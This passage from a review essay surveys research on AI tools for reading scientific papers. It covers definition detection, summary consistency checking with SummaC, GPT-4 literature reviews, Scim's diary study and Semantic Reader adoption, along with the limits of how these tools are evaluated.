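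People's attempts to check answers also failed. Some links were dead or led to the wrong page, and one researcher received invented references. People could not find a claim by searching the paper when the chatbot had reworded it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe an "illusion of relevance", in which an answer opens by paraphrasing the question and lists papers that have promising titles but do not support the point. Readers had to open the papers to discover this.

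The study had only 16 participants, so it cannot show how common any of this is. It does support InkSync's audit step, because someone who postpones checking needs a record of which passages came from the model. It also suggests that a list of links is a poor way to show sources, since these researchers often had to search a whole paper for the claim. ScholarPhi, by contrast, took readers to the exact sentence behind a definition.

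Some people compare several AI tools instead. Xu (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Research*, interviewed 18 US researchers who did this alongside traditional literature searches. Agreement between tools is weak evidence if they draw on the same material. *Just Checking* raises the same problem with checking a chatbot against a search engine, since both increasingly rely on overlapping sources that AI has already processed. InkSync's suggested searches, which open in Google, could also have this problem.

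### Learning from correct answers

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. They found that people who learned about a topic from a language model's summary risked developing shallower knowledge than people who used web search. This happened even when the core facts were the same, so better checking of AI answers would not solve the problem. They attribute the difference to the fact that people who search have to find and combine sources themselves, while people who read a summary do not.

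The difference affected the advice participants could give others. In one of the experiments, described in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. They found advice based on language-model answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, the writers' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with more at stake might therefore work harder with either tool.

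This more seriously challenges the idea that showing sources and prompting people to check is enough. A warning or a red number can help someone reject a false statement, but it does not make them work through a subject. The news chatbot's suggested questions might encourage more active reading or spare people the work of thinking of questions, and the 2021 experiment does not show which.

Outside the laboratory, people can read a summary and then keep searching. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied everyday browsing and found that using language models was associated with exploring more of the web. Curious people may be more likely to use chatbots, and people can visit more sites without understanding them. But the finding is evidence against the assumption that people who start with a summary usually stop there.

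## Measurements of machine output and observation of everyday use

Besides running laboratory experiments, Hearst and her collaborators have compared the output of programs, such as definitions and literature reviews, with work by people, and have observed people using reading tools in their own time. The programs, which date from 2020 to 2023, missed much of what a reader would need. The observations show that people adopt reading tools and find them helpful, but they do not show that the tools improve understanding.

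### Finding definitions in a whole paper

ScholarPhi needs definitions, which its designers extracted by hand for their experiment. In *Document-Level Definition Detection in Scholarly Documents*, Kang, Head and colleagues (2020) tried to automate this step. A definition detector has to identify sentences that contain definitions, then mark which words are the term and which are the definition. In "A biLM combines both a forward and backward LM", the term is "biLM", a type of language model, and the rest defines it.

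The team examined 113 sentences that the best existing detector had got wrong. The detector often mistook technical-looking words such as "equal" and "model" for terms that the sentence defined. The team's detector, HEDDEx, adds a language model trained on scientific papers, information about grammar and some simple rules. One rule rejects a sentence if the program has found only a term or only a definition in it. On a standard test of single sentences, HEDDEx raised the F1 score (the 0-to-1 measure that Scim's designers also used) from 0.61 to 0.73.

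Readers need the definitions from a whole paper, so two annotators marked every definition in two well-known papers. On these papers, F1 fell to 0.50. The program found only 34% of the wording marked as terms and 45% of the wording marked as definitions. It correctly classified 90% of the sentences as containing a definition or not, but 387 of the 485 sentences contained none, so labeling every sentence "no definition" would have been right 80% of the time.

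HEDDEx did worst on mathematical symbols, which its training data hardly covered. When a sentence contained several terms or symbols, it found only one. Symbols with more than one meaning also cause problems. Kang and colleagues cite a paper that uses *T* both for the representation of a word and for an operation on matrices. *T* also misled readers in the ScholarPhi experiment, who assumed that an incomplete list of meanings was complete. Researchers can use an F1 score to measure how many definitions are missing, but they need a study with readers to learn how people interpret the gaps.

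The score also gives every definition equal weight, although a reader may not need the definition of a common term and may be unable to follow the text without the meaning of one symbol. The two annotators' agreement on what counts as a definition was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so no program could have matched both of them.

Newer language models may do much better. In 2023, Lo and colleagues planned to test whether large language models could find definitions accurately enough for a public version of ScholarPhi. A year later, Lo and colleagues suggested that AI could also write definitions for terms that a paper never defines. Readers could not check such a definition against one in the paper, so it would matter more whether software can detect generated text that goes beyond its source.

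### Checking summaries against their sources

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem for summaries of news articles. Its method uses natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Programs could already do this almost as well as people for pairs of sentences. But when earlier researchers gave such a program a whole article and its summary, it detected errors little better than guessing. In one example, a program put the probability that an article supported its summary at 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the summary's last sentence.

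SummaC instead compares each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the source. In the same example, the source has four sentences and the summary has three. Each number in the table is the estimated probability that a given summary sentence follows from a given source sentence.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
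| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Best match** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simplest version of SummaC averages the best match scores for each summary sentence, which gives 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the average would be 0.985. SummaC then labels the summary consistent or inconsistent by comparing the average with a cut-off set using other examples.

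The average works less well for longer texts. If nine sentences scored 0.98 and a tenth scored 0.04, the average would still be 0.89, and the one false sentence could easily pass. The method can also reject a true sentence that combines facts from two source sentences, because neither supports all of it.

Omissions do not lower the SummaC score, because SummaC checks only the sentences that are in the summary. It therefore cannot penalize Paper Plain's summary of the lupus passage for leaving out a failed drug trial. SummaC also measures factual consistency with the source rather than truth, so a correct piece of background information counts as an error if the source does not contain it.

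The team tested SummaC on six collections of news summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. They measured balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent summaries equally, so guessing scores 50%. The simple version reached 72.1%. A trained version, which uses all the scores for a summary sentence instead of only the best one, reached 74.4%, five points above the best earlier method. Its results ranged from 63% to 90% across the six collections.

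These figures were a record in 2021 and do not show what current models can do. The simple version of SummaC scored 57% with an older inference model inside it and 72% with the best one then available. However, in 2024 Lo and colleagues still listed simplifying text without inventing content among the problems to solve before a tool like Paper Plain could be widely used. The 2026 ReLay study found that summaries tailored by a much newer model could still introduce false statements.

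### Connecting sources in a literature review

A text can describe each of its sources accurately without connecting them to one another. *Shallow Synthesis of Knowledge in GPT-Generated Texts* (2024) examines this failure in "related work" sections, where researchers explain how earlier studies relate to their own. The team took ten award-winning papers from a 2023 conference and removed this section from each. GPT-4 received each paper's title, abstract, introduction and conclusion, along with the titles and abstracts of the works cited in the missing section. It sorted these works into groups, gave a reason for including each work, and wrote a paragraph about each group.

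One member of the team also made an assisted version of each section by revising GPT-4's groups and draft in an editor called ScholaCite. This took 40 minutes to two and a half hours per paper.

To compare the three versions, the team drew a citation network for each text, linking any two works that appeared in the same sentence. The original sections averaged 48.3 links, the assisted ones 38.5 and GPT-4's own 12.3. In the original sections, a cited work was linked to 3.2 others on average, compared with 0.7 in GPT-4's versions. GPT-4 grouped the papers sensibly but mostly discussed them one at a time.

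One example compares paragraphs by human writers and GPT-4 about reasoning in language models. The human writers sorted earlier studies by the kind of reasoning they tested: arithmetic, commonsense, logical or symbolic. GPT-4 described one paper after another and joined the descriptions with phrases such as "rounds out this group". It did not explain how the studies differ.

Links are a rough measure of synthesis, because a sentence that cites five works produces ten links whether it compares them or merely lists them. The measure can also disagree with a close reading. The assisted versions did not differ significantly from the originals on any network measure, but in the reasoning example the team judged the assisted paragraph no better at synthesis than GPT-4's. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that human revision closes the gap, because there were only ten papers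 and one person made all the assisted versions.

GPT-4 also had only the abstracts of the cited works, and the 2023 version could handle only a few thousand words at a time, which made synthesis difficult. Newer systems can search for material themselves. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), for instance, uses a retrieval-augmented language model, in which a program first searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds. The study of GPT-4 therefore does not show how well current systems write literature reviews. Its method would also miss an important fault in their output, which is that a sentence can cite two works when neither supports it. The academic researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed had this problem with chatbots' citations.

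*Shallow Synthesis of Knowledge in GPT-Generated Texts* ends by advising that writing tools should not draft text independently of the author. The results fit this advice but do not test it, because the assisted versions also began as GPT-4 drafts. A study of a prototype called Relatedly comes closer to testing it. Relatedly collects published related-work paragraphs, gives each a descriptive title and tracks which cited papers the reader has seen. Lo and colleagues report that people who used it for 20 minutes wrote summaries that raters found significantly more coherent, insightful and detailed than those written with a more conventional tool. Because participants wrote the summaries themselves, the ratings partly reflect what they had understood.

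Fok's dissertation, *Human-AI Mechanisms for Scholarly Knowledge Synthesis* (2025), describes DimInd, a system that falls between these two approaches. DimInd uses a language model to turn a large collection of papers into a table, then into categories, and then into prose. Users can rearrange the categories before the model writes the prose, and can open the source passage for any cell in the table.

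### Two weeks of skimming with Scim

Scores like these don't measure how readers use a tool. Scim's diary study describes that use, but it didn't score whether readers were right. Fok and colleagues recruited 12 graduate students, most of them doctoral students. For ten days over two weeks, the students spent five to ten minutes a day skimming at least one paper, mainly from a recent conference on language processing, and then wrote in a diary. They used an ordinary document reader on the first day and Scim on the other nine.

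Of 105 diary answers about whether the highlights had helped, 74 (70%) were positive. Students valued Scim most for long stretches of text without figures and for papers outside their usual field. One wrote that the highlights made them slow down in a results section they would normally have skimmed. When a paper did not particularly interest them, the same student read the highlights as a summary instead of looking closely at the text. Both closer reading and less reading therefore count as successes in the tally of positive answers.

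The most common complaint was about missing context. Six of the 12 students found that some highlighted sentences made no sense on their own, and one described having to go back and forth to find the explanation. Scim sometimes highlighted only one item from a list of contributions, or failed to highlight results that were in bold in the paper.

The software also logged which features people used. All 12 students opened the side panel of highlighted sentences, nine times on average. Fok and colleagues write that nearly all the students adjusted the number of highlights both for the whole paper and for single paragraphs, but their log shows that only six did both. Three students accounted for 62 of the 79 uses of the paragraph buttons. Most of the others seem to have kept the default, so the designers' choice of how much to highlight matters a great deal.

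Some students came to trust Scim over the two weeks. One said that by the end they trusted the highlights for objectives and went straight to the highlights for results. This trust may have been justified, since two weeks is long enough to learn which highlights are reliable, or it may have been the start of overreliance. We can't tell which from the diary because nobody checked what the students had learned from a paper or missed. The diary included a question about which highlights had drawn attention to something they might otherwise have overlooked, but students could not report what they had overlooked because Scim left it unmarked.

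The Semantic Reader team later built Scim into the public reader. Fok describes a simpler version that drops the novelty category and keeps three kinds of highlight (goal, method and results). Users can change the number of highlights and their appearance, turn the margin markers on or off, and read the highlighted sentences in a list that works with screen readers. The first time a user opens a paper with these features, a small window shows where the controls are.

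### The public Semantic Reader

Scim was one of several prototypes that reached the public. By 2024, the free Semantic Reader also offered AI-generated summaries and features from CiteSee, which marks citations to show whether the reader has already seen or saved the cited paper. Clicking a citation opens a card about the cited paper, so the reader does not have to go to the reference list and back.

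In February 2023, the reader covered about 369,000 papers and had 10,000 users a week. In their 2024 article, Lo and colleagues reported more than 200,000 different users a month. The increase is clearly large, though we can't calculate a growth rate from a weekly count and a monthly count. Lo and colleagues present this adoption as validation of their approach of adding aids to existing PDFs.

The usage count is good evidence that many people find the reader convenient enough to use, which a laboratory experiment with paid participants cannot show. But the count includes anyone who used the reader, whether they relied on the highlights, clicked on a citation or only read the PDF. The reader is also connected to Semantic Scholar, the institute's search engine for papers, so some people may have used it because it was at hand when they wanted to open a paper. None of these figures measures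 whether people understood what they read.

The project's other prototypes provide some evidence about understanding. Lo and colleagues report that people understood a paper and the work that followed it better with CiteRead, which puts comments from later papers in the margin, than with a separate screen for browsing those later papers by facet. This benefit is more direct than the time savings from ScholarPhi and Scim, though it also comes from a laboratory study.

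Everyday use also reveals needs that a typical sample of graduate students would not. SciA11y converts PDFs into web pages that work with screen readers, and the team has processed 12 million papers. Blind and low-vision readers in a user study appreciated the result, but the software sometimes mixed footnotes into the main text and had difficulty with equations. Readers who depend on the converted version often cannot catch such errors by looking at the original page, as sighted readers can, so the same error rate does them more harm. Lo and colleagues found more generally that even slight model errors could harm readers, which a benchmark average does not reflect.

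Another prototype, Ocean, lets low-vision readers jump between related parts of a paper without losing their place. In a field study with groups of low-vision and sighted readers, participants valued links made by their teammates more than links made by strangers or software. Knowing who had made a link seems to have helped them decide whether to trust it, an assurance that links made by a language model lack.

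In *Science and Technology for Augmenting Reading (STAR)*, August, Head and colleagues (2026) name Adobe, Apple, Google and the Allen Institute for AI as organizations that have recently released AI features for working with documents. They cite Semantic Reader as an example of an augmented reading interface deployed at scale but give no newer count of its users.

### Evaluation as an open question in 2026

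This description comes from a proposal for a 90-minute workshop at the CHI conference in Barcelona in April 2026. Its eight organizers included Hearst, as well as Tal August and Andrew Head, who led the work on Paper Plain and ScholarPhi. The organizers expected about 30 participants, who would work in small groups on new interfaces, emerging problems in reading or methods of evaluation.

Groups working on evaluation would choose a goal, list the known methods for measuring it and look for gaps. August and colleagues suggest that these groups study how to assess comprehension more reliably and how to evaluate reading tools in everyday use. The evidence on the Semantic Reader tools is weakest in these two areas. Paper Plain's comprehension test found no clear gain, and Scim's diary study did not test comprehension. The people who designed these studies evidently consider their methods insufficient.

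The organizers also wanted participants to consider how these tools might harm reading. They planned to hand out short introductions to theories of comprehension and mental effort, partly to help groups identify harms that would otherwise be easy to overlook. In the call for papers on the website for CHI's *Science and Technology for Augmenting Reading* workshop, they ask for reports on tools already in public use, ways to evaluate reading remotely and at scale, and critiques of the whole idea of augmented reading.
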